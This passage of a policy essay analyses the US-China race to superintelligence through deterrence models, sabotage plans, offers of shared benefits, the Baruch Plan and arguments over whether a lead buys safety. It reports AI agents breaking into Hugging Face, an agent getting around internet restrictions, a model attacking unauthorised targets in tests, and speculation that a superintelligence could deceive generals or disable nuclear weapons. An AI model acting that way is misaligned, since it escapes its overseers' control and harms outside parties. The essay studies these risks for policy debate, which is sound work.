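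The victim may not know that anyone has attacked it. Jeremie Harris described a sabotaged laboratory whose staff notice only that a training run seems unusually full of bugs. Suppose innocent faults stall one training run in 10, and China secretly sabotages one in 20, stalling each one. When a run stalls, the chance that China is responsible is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 34 percent. A president could hardly go to war on that basis. Investigators might find better evidence, but it could lead them to a group that China trains and funds. Edouard Harris said such groups have almost all the techniques of the states behind them.

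The record gives some support to the threat of retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. They use this to argue that a red line can be vague and still work, but the same evidence helps advocates of dominance. Jeremie Harris was less encouraged by the American response to smaller provocations, saying that adversaries have done a lot of damage inside the country without consequence because American officials worried that any response might lead to nuclear war. Ruining a training run would be worse than planting malware in a power station but much less serious than a national blackout, so China could not be sure of retaliation and could increase the damage gradually to find out how much Washington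 would tolerate.

The comparison with Berlin is weakest when China thinks its survival is at stake. The Soviet Union could live with a Western outpost in Berlin, so it backed down and kept what it had. Chinese leaders who expected an American superintelligence to end their country's independence would expect to lose everything by backing down, so by the logic of preventive war they would accept a great deal of damage to prevent that loss. Aschenbrenner expects this problem, and told Patel that China would have an "enormous incentive for first strike" and might become desperate.

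A nuclear response would also put American cities at risk as long as China's arsenal worked. Golden Dome might reduce that risk, but it would give China another reason to fear for its deterrent. The threat of retaliation is therefore most reliable when China doubts that superintelligence would be decisive, but then China has little reason to attack anyway.

### Finishing before rivals respond

If an intelligence recursion took only a few days, the United States might have a superintelligence while China was still debating its response. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis argues that a recursion lasting days to weeks would be useless as a red line. They reply that most projections have the recursion taking months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt it.

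Nobody has run a recursion, so both estimates depend on assumptions about how fast AI researchers would work and how much would be left to discover. For illustration, the table assumes that when the recursion starts, superintelligence is ten years of research away at today's pace.

| Speed of research compared with today | Time to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 2 years |
| 10 times | 1 year |
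| 40 times | 3 months |
| 120 times | 1 month |
| 520 times | 1 week |

On this assumption, Hendrycks and Khoja's range requires a speed-up of about 5 to 40 times, while Abecassis's requires well over 100. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, imagining a decade of research in "a year, or a month". Those are speed-ups of 10 and 120 times, which span much of the gap between the two estimates. The time needed depends as much on the starting point as on the speed. If superintelligence were only one year of ordinary research away, a speed-up of 12 times would deliver it in a month. Jeremie Harris also left the question open, saying that slow hardware could stretch the process over years or that it might take weeks.

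In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that AI might go from roughly human level to substantially superhuman within months. This estimate is closer to Hendrycks and Khoja's than to Abecassis's. A recursion lasting several months would probably give a rival time to strike if it had already prepared its attacks. If China needed eight weeks to recognise a recursion, decide and strike, it could interrupt one that took six months but not one that took three weeks.

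Even a very fast recursion would leave the project exposed for a while. Aschenbrenner describes a period in which the superintelligence exists only as a program in a data centre, with no robots or factories to carry out its designs. China could end the American lead by destroying the building, and he thinks the temptation to strike first would be enormous during this period. He also thinks the danger could end early, because the superintelligence might deceive opposing generals or find an easy way to deactivate enemy nuclear weapons. He notes that a few hundred Spaniards toppled the Aztec Empire with a modest technological advantage. But the speed reply works only if this period is also short. If the recursion took one week and the first effective defence took six months, China would still have half a year to attack.

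A rival that expected a fast recursion would also have reason to act sooner. If China needed eight weeks to respond and expected the recursion to take three, it would have to start responding at least five weeks before the recursion began. At that point it could observe only preparations, such as a large data centre nearing completion, and many of those would belong to ordinary businesses. China would have reason to act early even if it were unsure how long the recursion would take. If it thought there was a 30 percent chance of a three-week recursion and a 70 percent chance of one that took a year, waiting for the start would mean a 30 percent chance of responding too late.

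Hendrycks and Khoja accept part of this. They write that if a recursion proved too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, states could adopt earlier lines with wider safety margins and make them credible through inspections. Those lines would forbid more of the ordinary research. So an American government that relied on speed would be safest if China did not expect it, but Chinese analysts can also read American forecasts and may therefore expect it.

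### Disabling the rival's project

The Harris brothers are the most explicit about offence. They write that every version of a national superintelligence project would have to include active operations against adversaries "right from the beginning". Aschenbrenner said much the same to Patel, that the United States needed to be working on "a Stuxnet for the Chinese project".

They argue that nobody knows how hard it would be to control a superintelligence, so the country in front may need a long lead to work on the problem. It could get one by moving faster, but that would bring the danger closer and add other risks. Edouard Harris said this forces a government to consider slowing its competitor instead. If the United States led by six months and delayed China by a year, it would have an 18-month lead without speeding up.

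In their report, the brothers propose quickly deploying against adversaries any AI capability that could gain time, and letting intelligence from those operations guide what the project builds next. Until researchers knew how to control a broad superintelligence, the brothers would favour the narrowest tools that could secure a lasting advantage. They also suggest exploiting rivalries within the Chinese leadership to disrupt its control of AI. They think the operations would have to begin before a crisis, because the operators they interviewed agreed that nobody knows whether such a capability works until they have used it on an adversary.

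The brothers admit that this could lead to escalation, but they answer that building superintelligence is probably threatening enough to provoke retaliation by itself, whoever builds it. That is reasonable for a project close to success, but they want to begin the sabotage years earlier. If China did not yet take superintelligence seriously, American sabotage would show it that Washington did.

Edouard Harris of Gladstone praised MAIM's proponents for being the first to argue openly for degrading a rival's capabilities. Under MAIM, a rival can avoid sabotage by holding back, but Gladstone's plan would have the United States sabotage Chinese projects to preserve its own lead, whether or not China held back. The operations might delay China, but they could not deter it, since it would have nothing to gain by stopping.

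The Gladstone report comes closer to MAIM when it suggests that better intelligence about Chinese progress might let the United States choose not to build superintelligence if it looked impossible to control. American sabotage could then help enforce a halt, though China would be unlikely to believe that this was the purpose while the American project was growing.

### When one side is better at sabotage

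Mutual restraint does not require equal skill. Let b be the chance that China would stop an American bid, W the value to the United States of a successful bid, and L its loss from a failed one, both measured against a situation in which the two countries hold back. The United States gains by making the bid if

(1 − b)W > bL, that is, if b < W / (W + L).

If W and L are equal, the threshold is one half. Suppose the United States could stop 95 percent of Chinese bids and China could stop 60 percent of American ones. If China also weighs success and failure equally, both would do better to hold back, despite their unequal skill. If China's figure fell to 30 percent, the United States would do better to bid. Restraint therefore depends on whether the weaker side can stop enough of the stronger side's bids. American skill can even encourage restraint, because a government confident that it could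 stop a Chinese bid has less reason to make its own out of fear.

Gladstone's plan would put this balance at risk by design, since it combines attacks on Chinese projects with efforts to find and disrupt Chinese agents. If it worked, b would fall. But if China could no longer get its hackers into American laboratories, it could turn to cruder methods, such as missiles. A large American advantage in covert sabotage might therefore make an open attack more likely.

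It is also unclear which country is ahead. Despite Stuxnet, Jeremie Harris said in 2025 that the United States had a very poor view of what was happening in Chinese AI and lacked China's ability to hold a rival's infrastructure hostage. He did not claim to know how capable China is, explaining that states use the smallest capability that will do the job, so outsiders see only the minimum.

That secrecy is bad for deterrence. If China could stop an American bid 60 percent of the time but Washington put the chance at 30 percent, Washington would make a bid it would regret. China could correct the mistake by demonstrating what it can do, but the Americans would then fix the weakness. Saboteurs often lose a capability by proving they have it, whereas a nuclear power can test a missile in public and still have a working deterrent.

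### If stopping costs as much as being sabotaged

If Rehman and colleagues are right that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged, L in the model is close to zero. If the gain from success were ten times the loss from failure, the United States would make its bid unless China had more than a 91 percent chance of stopping it. Abecassis likewise argues that sabotage would not hurt a determined state enough to deter it. This objection is a problem for MAIM and for anyone who expects Gladstone's operations to persuade China to give up.

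Hendrycks and Khoja answer partly by limiting the threat to especially dangerous methods, above all recursion, to encourage rivals to choose safer ones. A country that gave up recursion could keep its data centres, its AI industry and its human-directed research, so it would lose much less than one whose facilities a rival had wrecked. This answer works well for a government that mainly wants economic growth and a strong army, but poorly for one that wants a strategic monopoly, because recursion might be the only route to it.

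Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage can be useful even if it deters nobody. It would slow the builder and expose its intentions. Graduated attacks would also show the builder how far its rival was prepared to go, and each interruption would give governments more time to negotiate. In the longer run, they expect the same tools to help enforce agreements.

Delay is valuable if the alternative is a superintelligence that nobody can control. It is less certain to help with bargaining, because the builder might use the time to hide its project, as Iraq did after Osirak. Sabotage is more likely to get a determined builder to negotiate if the saboteur also has something to offer.

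### Why MAIM's failure would not be enough

Even if advocates of dominance proved that MAIM would fail, they would still have to show that the United States should bid for a monopoly. Several of the likely reasons it might fail also count against such a bid.

| Why MAIM might fail | What it would mean for an American bid |
|---|---|
| China correctly expects its nuclear deterrent to survive | The bid could not produce a strategic monopoly |
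| A recursion is too fast to interrupt | People have less time to keep control, and the United States could not interrupt a Chinese one |
| China attacks but cannot stop the project | The United States keeps its project and is in a conflict with a nuclear power |
| Threats of sabotage deter neither country | Both race, and China might win |

The case for a bid is strongest if China could not respond effectively, the United States could control the AI it built, and that AI would overcome every rival. The failure of MAIM might help establish the first condition, but not the other two.

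Beall calls talk of bombing data centres "irresponsible rhetoric" and wants the United States to outcompete China economically and militarily. But he distinguishes that competition from the race to superintelligence, which he thinks neither country can win and both must try to survive. He considers government control of AI development an extraordinary measure that might become necessary, and he wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with Beijing.

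## Replies that offer rivals a stake

An advocate of dominance could also try to remove China's motive for sabotage by offering it security and a share of what superintelligence produces. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, both propose this, but they want democracies to pull ahead before offering their main rival anything. The table compares their proposals with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American offer to put atomic energy under international control, and with the settlement that MAIM's proponents hope to reach.

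| Proposal | When rivals get the offer | What they would get | What they would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Once the United States is clearly going to win | Noninterference and the peaceful benefits of superintelligence | The race, and some freedom under nonproliferation and safety rules |
| Amodei, 2024 | Friendly countries first, adversaries last | The benefits of powerful AI, and no fight with a stronger coalition | Competing with the democracies |
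| Baruch Plan, 1946 | While only the United States had the bomb | Peaceful atomic energy and, at the end, American disarmament | National bomb programmes and the veto over punishments |
| MAIM's end state | While each side can still disable the other's projects | A negotiated share of the benefits | A recursion of their own |

### A coalition that leads first

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects China to accept a deal because it would know it could no longer win. The deal would also spare the United States a last attempt by China to wreck the project. But he expects the temptation to attack to be strongest during the race, and an offer made only once the outcome is clear would come too late to reduce it. The United States could announce its terms in advance, but China would then have to trust them for longer.

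Aschenbrenner models his proposal on nuclear nonproliferation, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and backed the rules with military power. He calls this the only path "that's been shown to work", but it worked mainly on countries without nuclear weapons. The Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 came 19 years after the first Soviet test, and it let the Soviet Union, which helped to draft it, keep its weapons. The precedent is therefore encouraging for offers to countries such as Brazil or Indonesia, but it doesn't show that America's chief rival would give up its weapons in exchange for peaceful technology.

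Amodei set out his version, an "entente" of democracies, in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". The democracies would secure their supply chain, build up AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. They would use the resulting military superiority to put pressure on adversaries, and would share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for supporting their strategy. Eventually, their isolated adversaries would be better off taking the same bargain. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, and hopes it could bring about an "eternal 1991" in which democracies stay ahead.

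The Chinese Communist Party would probably find Amodei's terms harder to accept. His coalition wants its partners to help promote democracy, and if China had to do the same, the Party could see the offer as a plan to end its rule. Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference avoids that problem. American officials already give similar assurances. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that on 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, denied seeking to strangle China or change its regime, while insisting on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. A later president could drop that assurance without consequence, so it gives China little evidence of how a United States with superintelligence would behave.

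Amodei has since written more about restricting rivals. In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), he opposed selling China chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. He also wanted democracies to avoid uses of AI that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. These limits are mainly meant to protect citizens from their own governments, though they could also reassure a rival. In September he included global cooperation in a call to slow AI development, according to ANI's "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development..." (September 2026).

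The American government has taken steps that resemble the opening of Amodei's plan. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI technology that could give an adversary a military or intelligence advantage, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). The partners include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so the group does not match his division between democracies and autocracies. China's foreign ministry objected to closed "small circles" in AI.

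### Why China might not believe the promise

Any promise to give rivals a stake has a commitment problem, because it binds the leader least when the leader is strongest. If the United States had a strategic monopoly, China could not punish it for breaking the promise.

In the earlier example of a declining state, let the losses from war be 0.5, so that fighting is worth 5. Suppose the rising state promises a share s of the future, and the declining state thinks it will keep the promise with probability h. If it breaks the promise, the declining state gets only the 5 percent it could expect from a later war. Waiting is then worth

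1 + 10[hs + 0.05(1 − h)].

If the declining state fully trusts the promise, a 40 percent share of the future is enough to prevent an attack. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the promise will be kept, the share has to be 75 percent. If it puts that chance at only 30 percent, even a promise of the entire future is not enough. The United States might therefore gain more by making a modest offer credible than by increasing the share in an offer its rival doubts.

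The example assumes the prize is fixed, whereas Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect superintelligence to make the world much richer. A small share might then leave China better off than it is today. The United States might give up little by sharing, so it would have a good reason to keep the promise. But China would still depend on American goodwill for its safety.

Libya's experience is discouraging. In 2003 Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in return for better relations with the West, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels to overthrow him. NATO governments were responding to his attacks on an uprising that nobody had foreseen in 2003. The United States would have to keep any promise of noninterference in China despite similar surprises, for as long as the American advantage lasted.

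### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a panel led by David Lilienthal proposed a way to give them up. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs, did much of the thinking behind the plan. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. It would spread its plants over several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have a warning and plants on their own soil.

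Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a harsher version to the United Nations on 14 June. It added punishments for violators, which the great powers would not be able to veto. The order of steps favoured the United States. Countries would first set up the controls, including inspections and a survey of uranium deposits. The Americans would release their knowledge in stages, and would stop making bombs and dispose of their stock only when the system was working. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and halt its own programme while the United States was still armed. Even after the last stage, the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb.

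Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and work out enforcement afterwards. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. Under his plan the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check for a secret Soviet bomb. In July, while the talks continued, the Americans tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent.

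Soviet officials objected that the authority would have a pro-Western majority and that inspection would violate their sovereignty. Stalin could also build his own bomb instead. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, his spies had supplied American designs, and his scientists tested a bomb in August 1949. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) portrays him as determined to have one, so a fairer plan might have failed too.

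Aschenbrenner could reply that Baruch made his offer too early, when Stalin was only three years from a bomb, and that his own proposed offer would come once China had no hope of catching up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is still close enough to believe it can catch up and that this complicates any talks, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Waiting until China lost that hope would make it more likely to accept the offer but less able to hold the United States to the terms. If Chinese leaders saw that moment coming, they might attack before then.

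### Making the promise harder to break

Shared ownership could give China a legal claim to part of the gains, for example through shares in the company that ran the American systems. But governments often confiscate enemy property in wartime. Physical possession would protect China better. If China hosted some of the data centres, or held one of two keys that a model needed to run, the United States would have to seize the data centres or obtain the key to cut China out. Lilienthal's panel relied on the same idea when it proposed spreading atomic plants among countries. But model weights, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied, and an American official with a spare copy could ignore the Chinese key.

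Foreign inspectors could check that the United States was not running a secret recursion or building weapons it had renounced. They would need access to some of the country's most valuable secrets, and American officials would be reluctant to grant it. If the United States expelled the inspectors, China would know that the promise might be broken, but the warning would be useful only if China could still respond.

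Staged transfers give each side a reason to comply, because it wants the next instalment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each remaining stage is worth 5 to the United States and that it could gain 20 by cheating. Once fewer than four stages remain, it does better to cheat. If China foresees this, it may refuse to start. Smaller stages help if they also reduce the gain from cheating, but nobody knows how to hand over a strategic monopoly in small pieces.

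The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked in stages, with sanctions relief coming after inspectors confirmed that Iran had cut its programme. The United States left in 2018 even though inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran could respond by enriching more uranium. If China dismantled its best AI projects under a similar deal and the United States then left, China might be too far behind to respond.

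An international project would give China a share from the start, so China would not have to depend on a winner's generosity. The project's members would have to agree on a host, and the host could seize the site. The United States would also have to give up its lead at the beginning, which Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want to avoid.

All of these arrangements work better if China keeps some independent power, such as a nuclear deterrent, strong AI of its own or the ability to disrupt an American project. To make a believable offer, the United States would therefore probably have to stop short of a monopoly.

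### A bargain from parity

Hendrycks and colleagues also hope for a bargain in the end, in which states would attempt a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, with little tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits. Aschenbrenner and Amodei also expect shared benefits, and Aschenbrenner wants common safety rules as well. Both men differ from MAIM's proponents over who should have the upper hand when negotiations begin.

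Under MAIM, China could still disable a project that broke the terms, so the United States would have to keep China satisfied throughout. This eases the commitment problem as long as the recursion is slow enough to interrupt. Eventually, however, someone would host a superintelligence and might be able to use it to prevent sabotage. The two countries would need joint control of the system before then, and they would be more likely to agree on this while neither was far ahead.

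Advocates of dominance have good reason to emphasise the drawbacks of parity. The United States would give up its lead and grant the Communist Party a say over superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's objection to a treaty, that the incentive to cheat would be too strong, applies here too. Parity between two great powers would also guarantee nothing to the rest of the world. If a country's share depended on its ability to sabotage the project, Brazil might get very little. Amodei's coalition would at least have a reason to court Brazil, because it would want support against the countries that held out.

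### The US-China dialogue of 2026

Chinese and American officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and further exchanges on AI's risks and benefits. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes these measures as part of an eight-point agreement that also covered tariffs. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026".

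Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents. The channel could matter for MAIM because the victim of a runaway agent might otherwise mistake the break-in for sabotage. But a saboteur could use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident.

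On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next exchange, and an opinion article in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November still described it as due that month. Whether it took place is unconfirmed.

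Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account called for human control of AI without naming any military limits, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

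The announced agenda does not include dividing the gains from AI or limiting either country's projects, and Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, though he expects further talks to help both governments understand the risks.

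## Whether a lead buys safety

If Washington and Beijing cannot agree to limit AI, the United States could still try to make its own systems safe before anyone catches up. Aschenbrenner's five-step case for dominance is mainly about military power, but in *Situational Awareness* he also argues that a "healthy lead" would be decisive for safety. He thinks the leader may have to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or spend much of its computing power on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. A country that is far ahead can use part of its lead to do this. A six-month pause would leave 18 months of a two-year lead, but it would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind.

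This arithmetic assumes the rival does not speed up in the meantime. Aschenbrenner himself warns that China might steal an automated AI researcher and run its own recursive self-improvement with less caution. In that case, an American pause would give China six months to catch up.

The leader also has to make progress on safety research during the delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) distinguishes the danger of keeping a model in use, which accumulates every month, from the danger of training a stronger one. If safety researchers make no progress, a pause only prolongs exposure to existing models. In Gan's illustrative calibration they do make progress, and slowing down reduces the risk more than devoting more computing power to safety. The calibration starts with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe when three labs compete, a figure borrowed from a published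 scenario. Making every lab spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent, reduces the chance to 54 percent. Slowing all three to the pace that is best for them jointly reduces it to 4 percent.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. For the sake of argument, they accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. They conclude that to win, a country would have to avoid war, losing control of the AI, and the collapse of its own democracy.

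Katzke and Futerman argue that war is likely because China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. They allow for three exceptions. China might not understand the stakes, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might keep its project secret, which they think is unlikely at the necessary scale. Or China might hold back from attacking because it expected to win, but this would require a race so close that the Americans had no time to spare for safety. Their most direct answer to Aschenbrenner is that a lead long enough to leave time for safety would also be long enough to convince China that it was losing, and so give it a motive to attack.

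In their view, only a very rapid jump in ability would produce a decisive advantage, because rivals would keep up or intervene if progress were gradual. Such a jump would make loss of control more likely because it would leave the least time to develop methods of control. An AI that could defeat every army would also be the worst one to lose control of. Even if the Americans kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as the country had over China, which would make a coup much easier.

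An advocate of dominance has two good replies. China may not know how far behind it is, because American companies do not release all their models, so the United States could have a real lead while China still hoped to win. With a two-year lead, the United States could also run recursive self-improvement slowly and stop to check each generation. Katzke and Futerman could answer that going slowly gives China more time to steal the work or attack it. Their argument is therefore strongest if China is well informed and good at sabotage.

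They also deny that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let q be the chance that China holds back. The United States does better to hold back when

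10q > 2q + (1 − q), that is, when q > 1/9.

So the United States would need to be only about 11 percent confident in China, and inspections could be far from perfect. But the result depends on how much a country gains by racing alone. If that outcome were worth 9, the United States would need to be more than 50 percent confident, and if it were worth 10 or more, no amount of trust would be enough. Aschenbrenner would presumably choose a high number, because he thinks a large lead would make an American victory fairly safe. Katzke and Futerman choose a low number because they think even a large lead would not make victory safe.

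### When a larger gap lowers the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the tradeoff between speed and safety among teams racing to build AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

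Suppose both of the top two teams know that the leader's capability is greater by Δ. To overtake a leader that takes precautions s, the runner-up would have to reduce its own precautions to just below s − Δ, which would also be roughly its chance of a safe victory. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore does not try to overtake if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, that is, if s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can safely raise its precautions to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ is larger than e. The risk of disaster is 1 minus the level of precautions.

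| Gap between the top two teams (Δ) | Risk of disaster if e = 1 | Risk of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

In this model, Aschenbrenner is right as long as enmity stays the same. But a monopoly bid would probably increase both the gap and enmity. If the gap grew from 0.25 to 0.4 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the risk would increase from 50 to about 56 percent. The risk falls only if the gap grows by a larger proportion than enmity does.

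More teams usually raise the risk, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every team knows all of them, and e = 1, the average risk is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. If no team knows any capability, including its own, the risk with two teams is only 50 percent. The actual gap then has no effect, because the leader does not know it is ahead and so cannot use its lead to be more careful.

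*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds instead that secrecy makes a slowdown harder to sustain. In its model, two firms watch each other over time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If each firm can hide its latest models for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions only once, so they can use information to judge how close their rivals are but not to reward restraint. The competition between the United States and China is more like Fudenberg and Koh's repeated game.

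Fudenberg and Koh also describe a leader that races until it is some distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The follower never stops racing. The leader pauses only if the danger is great enough. When the danger is low, both firms always race, and at intermediate levels either pattern can occur.

### How far ahead the United States is

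The United States had a clear lead on one general measure of AI ability in September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, "Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)", September 2026). Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its best model, ahead of two other Chinese models at 45 and 44 (SiliconANGLE, "Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family", September 2026).

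That comparison is between a closed American model and open Chinese ones, which anyone can download. Among the open models in Xiaomi's comparison, China was ahead. Companies in either country may also have better models that they have not released. In October 2026, for instance, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, according to The Next Web ("OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released").

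The 12-point gap is hard to convert into months. "Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3" (Artificial Analysis, September 2026) put the highest American score at 53 on 7 September, so the top score rose five points in about two weeks. At that pace, a 12-point gain would take about five weeks, but one release is not enough to establish a trend. China's shortage of computing power could also widen the gap.

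Hacking ability, which matters more for subnuclear dominance, may not follow the general scores. In British government tests with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra carried out a simulated attack on unauthorised targets in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests", September 2026). Both models are American, so the result suggests how quickly this ability can grow but does not show how far behind China is.

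None of these figures establishes a two-year lead. They also suggest that each leading American company's closest competitor is another American company, since OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 in early September. A company that paused would lose ground to its American rival long before China caught up. In Gan's model, when one lab slows to the best joint pace, the others slow only part of the way to that pace.

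Aschenbrenner's merged national project would avoid this problem, but it might need a much larger lead than he proposes. Gan's three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At the best joint pace, they would take 69 months. If China did not slow down, the United States would need a lead of about four years to take the extra 51 months without being overtaken.

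### Whether leaders would spend it

Anthropic has come close to adopting Aschenbrenner's reasoning as company policy. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that unconditional pledge and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", February 2026). The change supports the claim that a company in a close race will not stop, but it does not show that a company with a large lead would.

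OpenAI, however, paused some training without a clear lead. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face", August 2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs", September 2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", September 2026).

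The two August delays lasted weeks, not the six months Aschenbrenner has in mind. OpenAI acted because of visible failures. A more dangerous system might hide its faults, and its developers would then have no such reason to stop.

On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match it (ANI, "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...", September 2026). Evaluators may discover dangers, but they do not slow anyone down by themselves, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's piece was published.

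An experiment offers weak support for the idea that those ahead in a race take fewer risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between slow, safe steps and faster, riskier ones. Participants who were ahead tended to choose the risky step less often, provided both players had just played safe. But this was an exploratory finding, made after the planned hypotheses had failed. Participants who got ahead had often been less careful, and the winners still took more risks on average than the losers.

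The government would decide how to use a national lead. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes Washington would make safety an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Trump's refusal to put on "brakes" supports their objection. They also warn that apparent success in aligning AGI could make governments complacent about the stronger systems that followed.

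### How much risk, and for whom

A leader that paused would also have to decide when its system was safe enough. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Compton's limit of three in a million on the chance of igniting the atmosphere, but the evidence for this limit is weak. It comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, 14 years after the first atomic test, based on a conversation with Compton. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, later insisted that ignition was impossible and that nobody had accepted a small risk of it. The article is therefore better evidence of what Compton remembered than of a rule the Manhattan Project followed.

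The comparison is still useful because AI developers, unlike the physicists, cannot calculate the danger. If the risk of losing control began at 10 percent, it would have to halve about 15 times to reach Compton's limit of three in a million. A country with a two-year lead would have to halve the risk about every seven weeks to get there before the lead ran out. A government that took the limit seriously would probably have to give up its lead or never build the system.

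Other countries might want a stricter limit than the United States, because one state's loss of control would endanger all of them. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. But suppose a European ally expects China to keep control of its system and thinks Chinese dominance would be only a third as bad as extinction. For that ally, a 20 percent chance of Chinese dominance is as bad as about a 7 percent chance of extinction. That is lower than the 10 percent risk if the United States builds, so the ally would prefer the United States to hold back.

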